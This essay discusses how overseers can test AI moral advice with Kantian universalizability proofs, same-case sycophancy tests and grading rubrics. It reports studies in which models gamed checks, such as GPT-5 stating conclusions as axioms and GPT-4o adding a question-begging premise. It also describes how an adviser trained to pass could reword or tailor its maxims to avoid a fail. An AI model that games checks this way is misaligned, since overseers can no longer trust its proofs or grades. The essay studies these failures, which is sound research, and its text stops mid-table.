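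A partial remedy is to ask for a model, a small imaginary world in which all the premises hold and the maxim is a universal law. Isabelle has a tool for building such models, and Singh used it for her consistency check. If a maxim of false promising passed the check, the model might show everyone lying about their debts and every lender still believing them. An overseer who saw this would know which fact to add to the premises. She would still have to recognize that the world is absurd, but she could do so from her knowledge of lenders, without relying on a view about lying.

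### What people still have to write

Both systems rely on a person to write the maxim, and a proof assistant will process whichever version it is given. In Olson's example, Karli's murder of Jan can also be truthfully described as destroying a collection of cells, and a maxim about destroying cells may pass. Singh lists translating real situations into maxims as an open problem. In one of her examples, a drone is deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory to shorten a war. Something would have to write the drone's maxim and mention the hospital next door in it. She also mentions a man whose maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics say this maxim fails because there would be no more children if every man acted on it. Kantians answer that his real maxim is to marry the person he *loves*, which passes.

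The inference is mechanical, but a formal proof may make it harder to notice that the marker's ethical views have affected the wording of the maxim.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now write both the maxim and the facts in a formal language. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) describes an early system of this kind. A model generated facts about an action, and a solver tried to prove from these facts that the action violated one of several moral principles. People supplied the rules for each violation beforehand.

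Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, measured the success rate of a more ambitious version. They wrote 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. A language model translated each argument's premise, conclusion and explanation into a logic, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model could revise the explanation up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with a simple deontic logic in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted, succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). More elaborate deontic logics, including the one Singh used, led to more malformed formulas. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer validated arguments.

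In one revised argument, a patient badly confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion is that he ought to be given it. After the first proof failed, GPT-4o, working in Singh's logic, added the premise that when a refusal isn't autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. The proof then succeeded. Most people would accept that premise, but it assumes an answer to the moral question the argument was supposed to settle. The 77.67% measures how often the model could find sufficient premises, not whether they were true or were in the original argument.

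Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut tested for such additions in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), using 303 logic problems with known answers and no moral content. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the problems for Lean, another proof assistant. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, 87–99% of its output compiled, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof.

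They also tried fixing the translation before asking for the proof. GPT-5 then sometimes added axioms to the fixed translation. Of the 105 such additions the researchers analysed, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom. Comparing the two stages exposed the additions. DeepSeek-R1's errors were mostly in the translation itself, which had no earlier stage to compare it with. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the model checking the translations missed the error.

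Models have become much better at the formal side. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work with Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The model's accuracy across 37 benchmarks rose from 85.6% to 97.0%. They evaluated the quality of its programs separately, because a program can run successfully in Z3 even if it mistranslates the problem.

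Moral text usually has no known answer to check against, so the available figures don't measure translation accuracy. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model extract 185 dilemmas from classic novels and encode each as a situation and two duties. Z3 then checked whether either duty could be fulfilled alone but not both together, and 156 of the dilemmas (84%) passed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* acknowledges that Z3 checks the encoding and not the story, so a dilemma could pass because the model had misread the novel. The encoding also cannot express that one duty outweighs the other. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), a study of contradictions between models' moral answers, used human annotators alongside the models that wrote the formulas.

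A model may also decide on the answer before it writes any formulas. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts at scheduling problems and similar puzzles, in which a model was supposed to leave the solving to a program it wrote. In 85% of them, the model first solved part of the puzzle in its reasoning. Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 9% copied at least part of the model's answer, including any mistakes in it. Telling models not to do this reduced the behaviour by only a quarter. Hiding the puzzle's values behind placeholders until the program ran removed 97% of it, without reducing accuracy.

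An overseer could borrow the idea by having a model list the facts about used-car sales before it sees the adviser's verdict on the gearbox. Without changing the list, she could then compare it with the facts in the finished proof, which would reveal additions like GPT-5's. But if the list misdescribes how buyers respond to silence, the proof will contain the same mistake, and only someone who knows the market is likely to find it.

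## Testing language models by changing who is asking

The tests so far start from a stated principle, and much of the difficulty has been in stating it. But an overseer can, without stating a principle, check whether a language model judges like cases alike. In a same-case test, the overseer describes the same case to the model twice, changing only a morally irrelevant feature such as who is telling the story, and sees whether the verdict changes. The test relies on the requirement that Hare considered part of the meaning of "ought", but nobody has to work out what the buyer wants or how badly. It also suits models better than people, who may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent.

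### The used car, asked twice

Suppose the seller of the car with the worn gearbox asks an AI adviser about his silence, and the buyer asks the same adviser about the same sale. An overseer could run the test like this:

1. Choose the change. Here it is who is asking.
2. Hold everything else fixed. Both versions mention the worn gearbox, the price, how hard the fault was to find and the fact that the buyer didn't ask.
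3. Ask the same question about the same act. "Was the seller entitled to keep quiet?" works in both versions. "Did I do anything wrong?" doesn't, because it is about a different man each time.
4. Put each version to the model many times, in separate conversations, to see how often it disagrees with itself when nothing has changed.
5. Count how often the verdict differs between the versions, and compare that with the disagreement within each version.

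Holding everything else fixed takes some care. In the original case, the seller asks before the sale, when the buyer has never heard of the fault. Both men therefore have to write in after the sale, and the buyer needs some way of knowing what the seller knew. If the seller confessed, he is more honest in the buyer's story than in the original. If the buyer found an old repair estimate in the glovebox, the seller's story should mention the estimate too.

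The noise matters because models usually choose their words partly at random. Say the model approves of the silence in a fraction $p$ of runs when the seller asks and $q$ when the buyer asks. Two answers drawn from different versions disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers drawn from the same version disagree, averaging over the versions, with probability $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

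$$(p - q)^2,$$

which is the disagreement due to the change of speaker. With invented figures of $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.25$, answers to different versions disagree 70% of the time and answers to the same version about 28% of the time, so the speaker accounts for 42 points. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, the answers still disagree half the time, but the speaker has nothing to do with it.

A model with the first pair of figures tells most sellers that they were entitled to keep quiet and most buyers that the seller wasn't. Only the principle that whoever asks is in the right would give both answers, and it contradicts itself when both men ask about the same sale. Siding with the speaker therefore fails the universalizability test. The verdict on the silence must be the same for both men, but they may still need different advice, since an adviser can consistently tell the buyer to ask for some money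 back and the seller to offer it.

### Rewording the story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how rewording affects models' moral judgments, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then produced 129,156 judgments on whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or whether more information was needed.

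Three of the rewrites made surface changes, such as dropping a sentence or adding one about the weather. Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon, and the other told the story in the third person about "the main person". The remaining six added a persuasive remark, for example that the narrator's friends all agreed with him.

| Model | Surface changes | Point of view | Persuasive remarks | Disagreed with itself |
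|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface changes had no more effect than noise, but the last column isn't quite the right comparison. It gives the share of posts on which three runs of the original disagreed, whereas a flip is one new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. If a model gives its usual verdict nine times in ten, three runs will include a disagreement 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. The true noise is therefore lower than the table suggests, perhaps by half, and the surface changes may have had a small effect.

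The flips under changes of point of view are well above the noise by any measure. Their cause is less clear, because the instructions and answer labels changed along with the story. On 100 unaltered posts, changing the instructions alone had about as large an effect. Verdicts changed in 22.8% of cases when the model had to explain itself before judging, and in 22.5% when the same instructions moved to the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions. Much of the 24.3% could come from the new labels. Neither rewrite swapped the parties, so the figure shows that presentation matters, but not that models favour whoever is speaking.

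Across all the rewrites, 58% of flips reversed the verdict on the narrator. The others were smaller changes, such as from blaming the other party to blaming nobody. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

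Extended reasoning barely increased agreement across three sets of instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could run two of the models with and without it, and agreement rose by 1.4 points for Claude and 2.7 for DeepSeek.

### Siding with whoever is speaking

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested whether models favour the speaker by having them judge conflicts as told by each side. The test was part of a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users or agree with them too readily. They took 1,591 posts from the same forum in which the voters had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the wrongdoer's side. Eleven models then judged both versions, answering only that the speaker was or wasn't at fault. The score is the share of conflicts in which a model cleared both speakers.

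On average, the models cleared both speakers in 48% of conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22%, GPT-4o at 40% and Llama-3-8B at 68%. A model that answered by tossing a coin would clear both speakers 25% of the time, so the low rates are weak evidence for or against favouritism, but the high rates are hard to explain without it.

The models may be favouring the slant of the story more than the person typing it. Putting both versions into the third person lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 40% to 35%, and left Llama-3.3-70B's almost unchanged. GPT-4o's retelling may also leave out the worst of what the wrongdoer did, in which case "not at fault" may be the correct answer to the story the model was given. In a short audit, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important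 details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the effect was still substantial. Wang also measured a rate of 49% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, against 66% for DeepSeek V3, so reasoning may reduce favouritism more than it reduces sensitivity to changes in the instructions.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test in spring 2026 on 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model both through its API, which developers and most researchers use, and through the chat website that the public uses.

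| Model | Cleared both speakers, API | Cleared both speakers, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Noise doesn't explain these gaps. Klem and Peters put every pair to each website three times, and 91.4% of the pairs got the same classification each time. They could not tell which feature of the websites made the difference. An overseer who runs a same-case test through the API may get the wrong picture of the adviser that the man with the car is using.

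### Picnics and bad smells

Psychologists have reported that people help others more when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running nearby. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in language models. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, and placed them before moral questions. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three or four billion parameters. They measured how far the probability of each answer moved, so a shift in their results doesn't always mean that the model's most likely answer changed, as when that answer's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.65.

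On questions with an obviously right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose that answer by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of the drop came from having any unrelated text before the question, since the gap between unpleasant and neutral texts was at most 9 points for any model. Unpleasantness mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. An unpleasant text raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would call such behaviour wrong by 48 points compared with no text, and by 53 compared with a neutral one. On longer posts from the Reddit forum, the shifts reached 28 points but followed no consistent direction.

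*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tested eight newer models on 1,000 short cases, with and without irrelevant material, and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each case instead of giving a verdict. The irrelevant material was either one of the texts from Shaw and colleagues, a set of extra details, or an unrelated chat. Adding it often changed the length of a model's list, but the content stayed much the same, as measured by a program that compares meanings.

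The two results are compatible, because a model can identify the same features but weigh them differently. Comparing meanings may also miss differences that affect the verdict. "The buyer asked about faults" and "The buyer did not ask about faults" are very similar sentences, but the verdict on the seller may depend on which one is true.

### Scoring contradictions and consistency

Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether a model contradicts itself while reasoning within one school of ethics (duty-based ethics, utilitarianism or virtue ethics). For each school and scenario, they wrote three versions of a question, translated the model's answers into modal logic and compared them in pairs. Suppose one answer about the car becomes $O(t)$, "the seller is obliged to tell", and another becomes $P(\neg t)$, "the seller is permitted not to tell". These contradict each other because nobody is permitted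 not to do what they are obliged to do.

The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. The top figure is weak evidence about language models in general. The three models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and Gemini agents did part of the translation, which may have introduced some of the contradictions. The versions of each question also raised slightly different moral tensions, so it can be right to answer them differently.

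*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) measures universalizability with a score called Value Consistency Across Dilemmas. Ten copies of a model talk as a group for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator increasingly pressures them with sexual remarks, shaming and threats of exclusion. Each response to that pressure is labeled with its dominant value, such as protecting autonomy, keeping the group together or obeying authority. An agent's score is the share of pairs of its responses that have the same label. If an agent protects autonomy three times and obeys authority once, three of its six pairs match, so it scores 0.5.

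The score rewards an agent for acting on the same value in cases that differ, so it doesn't measure universalizability. An agent may have good reason to put autonomy first when the group is pressing someone to talk about sex, and cohesion first when the group is about to throw someone out. An agent that protected only its friends' autonomy could also score a perfect 1, as long as it acted on autonomy every time.

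The number means little by itself. In Japanese, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average, 0.411, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 close behind at 0.384. Fukui calls Claude's consistency principled but attributes Llama's to repeating one defensive formula. The distinction is based on a separate count of words and phrases that suggest deliberation, which averaged 45.3 for Claude and 9.4 for Llama.

### Which differences should count

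In a same-case test, somebody has to decide that the change is irrelevant. This is often easy. Nobody thinks, for example, that the weather affects what a seller owes a buyer. But Shaw and colleagues removed texts about events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from ordinary duties. For *A Scalable Approach*, two experts checked a sample of 30 altered cases and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter.

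Agreement is less likely when the change affects the people involved. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, altered moral dilemmas much as the other studies did, but chose changes they considered morally relevant. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described suffering more vividly or turned a stranger into a relative. They point out that a law-abiding person who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for his own child. They asked each question 60 times, varying the wording and answer order to average out noise. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

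People's answers also shifted. In a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas, the shift was 12.2 points when the person affected was a relative, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. For most models, by contrast, explicit benefits had the largest effect.

Whether a verdict should change when a stranger is replaced by one's own child is a moral question. A utilitarian may consider the replacement irrelevant and mark a model down for changing its verdict. A marker who thinks parents owe their children more will mark the model down for not changing it. Counting changed verdicts is mechanical, but choosing which change to test takes moral judgment, so markers with opposed views may run different tests on the same model.

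A change of viewpoint can also convey information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites may have altered how deliberate an act looked or how close the people seemed. In the car case, a seller who asks whether he did wrong has at least had second thoughts, and a buyer who complains has shown that he minded. An adviser who hears one side also has reason to wonder what the other would add. The overseer can remove some of these differences by saying in both versions that the two men agree on the facts. The case of the man with the tea is harder, because the models that turned against him may have reacted only to a turn of phrase, or may have inferred from it that he wasn't listening to his girlfriend.

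### The stock answer

A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on a same-case test. The *ELEPHANT* score counts only the conflicts in which a model clears both speakers, so a model that blamed every speaker would get the ideal score of 0 while blaming the wronged party every time. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned small Llama models to be less sycophantic. Two of the models scored 0 but gave neither verdict on most prompts.

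Vague advice also looks consistent. An adviser will seem very steady if it sympathizes with everybody and recommends an honest conversation, or if it lists "harm, honesty and fairness" as the relevant features of every case. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent models a story without asking for a verdict, 21.0% of the replies gave none, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. *A Scalable Approach* guards against empty consistency by relying on earlier evidence that models do well on cases without noise. An overseer with a new model would have to collect that evidence, and would need it even more if the developer had trained the model to be consistent.

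Counting the conflicts in which a model blames both speakers catches a model that blames whoever asks, but not one that always blames the seller, because that model gives the same verdict whoever asks. To catch it, the overseer also needs pairs of cases in which the verdict should change. In one version, the seller doesn't mention a gearbox fault and denies it when the buyer asks. In the other, he describes the fault before taking the money. Hardly anyone, Kantian or utilitarian, would blame both sellers equally, and a model that does so is ignoring relevant facts. The overseer should report results on these pairs separately, because a model that always blames the seller scores 100% on the pairs that should match and 0% on the pairs that should differ.

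Easy contrasts expose only crude stock answers. A model could get all of them right and still say "the seller should have told the buyer" in every disputed case, whether the fault was a worn gearbox or an unreliable radio. A person who believed that sellers must disclose everything would give the same replies, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the model is applying a strict principle or repeating a phrase.

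## Grading a step

An overseer who has a lot of advice to grade needs a checklist, and "passes universalization" is an obvious candidate for an item. Whether it would work depends partly on how well such checklists work in general. Philosophers have written a thousand of them for *MOREBENCH*, and other researchers have since examined them.

### The philosophers' marking sheets

The sheet for each scenario in *MOREBENCH* has between 20 and 49 criteria. The expert who writes it sorts the criteria into five groups: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, helping the person decide, and avoiding harmful or illegal advice. The expert also gives each criterion a weight, from +3 for "critically important" to −3 for "critically detrimental". A second expert can edit the sheet, and the researchers then review it. A response scores 100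 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative one, and 0 if it does the opposite.

The sheets don't seem to favour one conclusion over another, which is the most encouraging result for an overseer without an answer key. The researchers took 30 dilemmas with two options each. One group of experts wrote good reasoning for an option assigned at random, and another group wrote good reasoning for the other option. The two groups' reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. Thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias, but a large one would probably have shown up.

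A language model did most of the marking. To choose it, the researchers compared models with human experts on 7,176 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which falls when a model ticks a criterion the expert didn't or misses one the expert ticked. On the kind of response each model handled worst, GPT-5 scored 77.5 out of 100 and GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 at about an eightieth of the cost, so the researchers used the cheaper model. Its mistakes may matter little in an average over thousands of criteria, but they matter a good deal to an overseer checking a single step.

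A companion set of 150 scenarios covers five moral theories. Experts wrote the criteria for each theory using only that theory's reasoning. Models averaged 65.9% on the Kantian part, the highest of the five, compared with 64.8% on utilitarianism and 58.0% on virtue ethics. The Kantian score measures how much of the content Kantian experts looked for appeared in the models' reasoning, so a model could score well and still make a mistake about the universalized world at the decisive step.

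The results for the main set suggest where such errors might occur. In their written reasoning, all the models did better at avoiding harmful advice (72.0–85.5% of criteria) than at weighing considerations (26.9–65.1%). Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. These models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but a model will still gain from making more points if the grading sheet counts them.

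Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the models reason better than these scores suggest. They had models write a sheet for each case, as the experts had done, then checked how much of the experts' content the models' sheets contained. On 100 cases, three leading models captured 83.6–89.0% of it, whereas their ordinary answers to the same cases had scored about 70%.

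That comparison may overstate the models' performance, because a long list of general points will match many specific ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and rather old model, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations, but accept that this is different from organizing them into a good argument.

They also found 2.26 points that appeared only in the models' sheets for every point that appeared only in the experts' sheets. GPT-5.4 helped make this comparison and had the highest ratio of the 11 models, 4.44, so it may have favoured its own work. But the other ten models also raised more unique points than the experts did.

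The most important finding for an overseer is that the wording of criteria affects scores. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44% of the experts' sheets broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those sheets to comply, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, although the responses hadn't changed. Experienced philosophers had written the original criteria, and colleagues had reviewed them. "Passes universalization" is much vaguer than most of those criteria, so an overseer should expect its wording to affect the marks at least as much.

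### An aid for the reasoner

A developer can also recommend this kind of thinking to the model itself, without grading anything. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, does something close to this. For borderline requests, it suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best reply to all of them. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

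One example is a user who asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

This exercise universalizes the adviser's reply, while Kant's test universalizes the user's maxim. It considers only the people who would plausibly send the message, much as the formula from the fishing studies counts only those who would act if they felt free to. It also suits the used-car case rather well, because an adviser with enough users brings about part of the universalized world. Suppose half the owners of faulty cars ask the same AI, and all of them follow its advice to keep quiet. If a tenth of the other owners keep quiet anyway, the share of silent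 owners rises from 10% to 55%. On the earlier figures, the price a silent seller gets falls from £5,935 to about £5,690.

Askell and colleagues call the exercise "useful", which makes it an aid rather than a criterion. That fits their preference for good judgment over decision procedures, though they grant that clear rules make violations easier to identify. A reasoner can drop an aid when it doesn't suit the case, but someone grading a step has less freedom, because other people will rely on the grade and need to know what it measures.

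### Five lines instead of one

The single line involves several questions that an overseer can mark separately. The sheet below combines the tests, repairs and errors described in earlier sections. Nobody has yet measured how well markers agree when using it.

| Line | What two markers should agree on | What needs moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the maxim match the advice? | Whether the text supports each part of the maxim, and whether changing a fact changes the advice | Which of several fair wordings to test |
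| 2. Is the maxim free of tailoring? | Whether it contains names or dates, and whether the advice stays the same without a detail | Whether a remaining detail is morally relevant |
| 3. Are the factual premises listed and plausible? | What is on the list, and what evidence supports it | Very little, if the premises really are factual |
| 4. Does a contradiction follow? | Whether the proof is valid and uses the premises it should | At Kant's second check, which purposes every rational person has |
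| 5. Does the verdict survive role reversal? | Whether the AI gives both parties the same verdict | Whose wishes count, and how much |

The first two lines check the marker's own work more than the AI's. If the maxim doesn't match the advice, or contains a detail the advice doesn't depend on, she has tested the wrong thing and should reword the maxim before going on.

Markers may well disagree about whether a premise on line 3 is plausible, but this is an ordinary factual disagreement. A Kantian and a utilitarian who disagree about how many owners of faulty cars speak up can both consult a survey. The danger is that a moral premise is listed as if it were factual, as when GPT-4o completed a proof by adding that the duty to treat a confused patient takes precedence over his refusal.

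Line 4 is the most mechanical to grade, at least for Kant's first check. A proof assistant can do that check, provided someone confirms that the proof used the premise about trust and didn't succeed by accident. Line 5 is the least mechanical because, although it is easy to present the same sale to the AI from the buyer's side, Hare's full test also requires the grader to compare the strength of two people's preferences and decide whether uninformed ones count.

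To test the sheet, an overseer could give the same steps to convinced Kantians and convinced utilitarians and measure their agreement on each line. Raw percentages would again overstate agreement, since two markers who each fail a quarter of the steps at random will agree on five steps in eight. Agreement on the whole sheet will be lower than agreement on any one line. If two markers agree 90% of the time on each line and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all five lines only 59% of the time. Reporting the lines separately would show whether the markers' disagreements come from the facts or from their ethical views.

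### Four possible results

With the five lines filled in, the overseer can give the step one of four results:

- Fail, if its maxim leads to a contradiction or the verdict doesn't survive role reversal, and the premises behind that failure are plausible.
- Pass, if it survives both tests and the premises are plausible.
- Pass with doubtful premises, if the result depends on a premise that she can't confirm.
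- Not applicable, if the step makes no claim about what people may or ought to do, or makes a claim that binds only the speaker.

A step can't be graded "fail with doubtful premises". A contradiction shows only that the maxim, its universal adoption and the listed facts can't all hold. If one of those facts is doubtful, the mistake may be in that fact, and the overseer hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the maxim. She should pass the step for the time being and write down which premise to check. She will miss some correct fails this way, but she will be prepared to defend the premises behind every fail she gives.

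A step fails if it fails either line 4 or line 5, and the grader should record which. The hotel owner who turns away black travellers passes line 4 but fails line 5. The woman who plays tennis while others are at church fails line 4 but passes line 5, because nobody has a complaint against her. A fail on line 4 alone, with no identifiable victim, is therefore worth a second look.

### Marking the advice about the car

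Two of the three steps in the AI's advice, the report of fact and the final inference, are graded "not applicable". The remaining step is "A seller may keep silent about a hidden fault if the buyer has not asked."

1. The step gives the circumstances and the act but no goal. Suppose that the overseer asks the AI to complete it and gets "in order to get the price of a sound car". She also reruns the question with a buyer who did ask, and the advice changes as it should. The maxim matches.
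2. The maxim contains no names, dates or coin tosses. Some markers will think it makes no moral difference that the buyer didn't ask, but the advice depends on it, so it stays in.
3. The premises are the facts about the market listed earlier. Most are plausible for any used-car market. The exception is that most owners of faulty cars speak up, which may be true in one market and false in another.
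4. If nine in ten owners do speak up, the contradiction follows as before, because universal silence would lower the price.
5. The earlier sums came out against silence on one guess about the two men's circumstances and in favour of it on another. The overseer knows neither man's finances, so this line settles nothing.

An overseer with a survey showing that nine in ten owners disclose faults should mark the step "fail" because of line 4. Without such evidence, she should mark it "pass with doubtful premises" and note that the result depends on how many owners disclose. Two overseers could therefore both use the sheet correctly and still give the same sentence different marks. The note records what they would need to find out to agree.

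### What a mark is worth

An overseer also needs to know how often the marks are right. The rates here are invented, because nobody has measured real ones. Suppose she marks 100 moral steps, 20 of which are wrong. Using the sheet, she passes 30% of the wrong steps and fails 15% of the sound ones. For now, both kinds of pass are counted together.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 6 | 14 | 20 |
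| Sound steps | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Of the 74 steps that pass, 6 (8%) are wrong. Of the 26 that fail, 14 (54%) are wrong. A fail is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss as a sign that a step is wrong, even though the test catches 70% of wrong steps and clears 85% of sound ones. This is because sound steps are four times as common as wrong ones, so the 15% of them that fail make up nearly half of all fails.

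The same marks mean different things for different advisers. Let $w$ be the share of steps that are wrong, $a$ the share of wrong steps that pass and $c$ the share of sound steps that fail. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)(1-c)}$$

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{w(1-a)}{w(1-a) + (1-w)c}$$

With $a = 0.30$ and $c = 0.15$ as before, the results are:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Passes that are wrong | Fails that are wrong |
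|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% | 54% |
| 50% | 26% | 82% |

Four in five fails are false alarms when the adviser is very good, and about a quarter of passes are wrong when it is bad. An overseer therefore needs to know roughly how good the adviser is to interpret either mark. The table assumes that $a$ and $c$ are the same for every adviser, which may not hold if a developer has trained the adviser to pass.

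Estimating $a$ and $c$ would require steps that people already know to be right or wrong. An overseer could use cases that Kantians and utilitarians judge alike, such as a seller who denies a fault when the buyer asks. But the tests do best on easy cases, so rates measured on them will probably overstate how well the tests do on disputed steps like the one about silence.

The marks are more useful for deciding what to read. If the overseer has time to study 26 of the 100 steps closely and picks them at random, she can expect to find about 5 of the 20 wrong ones. If she reads the 26 fails instead, she finds 14. To find the remaining 6, she would have to read all 74 passes. Separating the passes with doubtful premises could shorten that search. If there were 24 of these and 4 were wrong, that would be one in six, compared with one in 25 of the clean passes.

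She could also change how lines 4 and 5 combine. Suppose each line alone has the rates above and their errors are independent. If a step fails when it fails either line, only 3% of the steps that pass are unsound, but 40 steps fail and more than half of those are sound. If a step fails only when it fails both lines, about 12 steps fail and 84% of those are unsound, but nearly 12% of the steps that pass are unsound too. The first rule suits an overseer who worries about bad advice getting through, and the second suits one who can tolerate few false alarms. In practice the gains would be smaller, because both lines rely on the same maxim and many of the same facts, so one mistake can make both give the wrong result.

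Passing every step is also weaker evidence about a whole argument than it looks. If each passed step independently has an 8% chance of being wrong, an argument with five passed moral steps has about a one-in-three chance of containing a wrong one.

If a step passes the test, the overseer can let routine advice through without reading the step herself, but she shouldn't tell the user that the advice is morally sound. She should still read the step if it shows a warning sign of a false positive, such as a rare situation with high stakes.

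If a step fails, she may hold the advice back while she reads it. She should start with the premises and ask the AI what else supports the step. She shouldn't reject the step just because it failed, since nearly half of the steps that fail are sound when one step in five is wrong. If the survey of car owners holds up and the AI has no better argument, she can tell the seller that he may not keep quiet to get the full price, but she can't yet tell him that he must mention the gearbox.

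## What happens when a model is trained to pass

The error rates in the previous section are for an adviser whose developer has not used the marks in training. A developer might well want to reward the model for every step that passes. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that passed, whatever made them pass.

Suppose the AI adviser gets a reward whenever its advice about the gearbox passes. It could learn to tell sellers to mention the fault. It could also keep telling them to stay quiet, but change the maxim's goal from "to get the price of a sound car" to "to avoid an embarrassing conversation", so that staying quiet passes Kant's first check. It could tailor the maxim instead. Or it could drop the moral claim and write "Most sellers don't bring it up", which the overseer would have to mark "not applicable". All four responses avoid a fail, but only the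 first changes what the seller does.

### A model rewarded for arguing well

The closest experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind, where De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used their 156 dilemmas from novels to train a small Gemma model. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. Training went like this:

1. The model received a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers arguing from that framework.
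2. The same model then acted as judge and compared every pair of answers, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, minus a deduction for being longer than the other seven.
4. Training made the winning kind of answer more likely. It acted directly only on the visible answer and left out the working that the model writes first.

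The judge agreed reasonably well with people. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it chose their favourite in 78.5% of the pairs where its preference didn't depend on the order of the arguments. But the model mostly learned a tone. Of the features of style the researchers measured, the reward favoured "must" and "should" the most, and these became much more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became less common. The tone was much the same for every framework, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer in the answers that were supposed to be Kantian.

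The researchers then tested the model on material it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before | After |
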